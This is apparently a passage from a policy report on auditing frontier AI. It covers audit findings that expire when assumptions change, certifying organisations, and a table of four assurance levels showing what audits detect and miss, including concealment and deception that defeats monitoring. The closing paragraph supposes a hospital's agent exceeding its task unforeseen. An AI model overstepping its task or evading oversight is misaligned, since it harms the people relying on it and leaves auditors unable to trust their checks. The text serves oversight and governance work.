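For a failure with no known fix, it makes more sense to tie expiry to a condition. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit finding list the assumptions behind it and lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true. Suppose an auditor tests an email assistant in March, when it can only read and reply, and in May the supplier lets it make payments too. The March result may have been accurate, but the product has since changed, so the result should expire in May, whatever date the certificate shows.

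Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees had the same worry about certificates for language models, which change so often that a certificate might lose its value soon after it is issued. They thought certifying the organisation might work better. Brundage and colleagues combine the two approaches by checking each thing about as often as it changes. Auditors would examine a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year, do a further review after a new release or a serious incident, and automatically monitor settings and behaviour that can change daily.

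This could work for standards if claims of conformance expired while the text stayed in force. Companies would still have the guidance, but a supplier would have to requalify after adding a new tool or after a researcher published an attack that defeated a required safeguard. Suppliers would have an incentive to call each change minor, so the standard would need to list the changes that count or have an independent party decide.

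### Four levels of assurance

A claim of conformance doesn't show how thoroughly anyone checked the product. Brundage and colleagues address that problem with four AI Assurance Levels, which show how much confidence people can place in an audit of a frontier AI company. The costs and dates below are the authors' own rough estimates from January 2026:

| Level | Length and cost | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | When feasible |
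|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in safeguards | Anything the company conceals | Already |
| 2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Sloppy practice and selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Perhaps early 2027 |
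| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, even about fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Perhaps late 2027 |

At the first level, auditors largely take the company's statements at face value. At the second, they repeat some of the company's own tests, interview staff and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. The top two levels would require investment in new technology, and the fourth borrows from how countries verify arms control agreements. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Several of them work for organisations that test or insure AI systems, so they have an interest in more auditing, but their table gives an unusually frank account of what each kind of audit would miss.

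Grading suits weaknesses that a company could fix or avoid but might neglect. An auditor at the second level could check whether a developer had the monitored gateway that the October practices recommend, or only a document describing one. That would make it harder for a careless company to make the same claim as a careful one.

It helps less with a failure that nobody can fix, because the levels measure confidence in the auditor's conclusion. An auditor could reach the third level and conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. Even a favourable report at that level would not rule out unknown weaknesses in the best available methods for making models behave as intended. A hospital could therefore buy an agent from a company that had hidden nothing from its auditors, and the agent could still exceed its task in a way that neither had foreseen.
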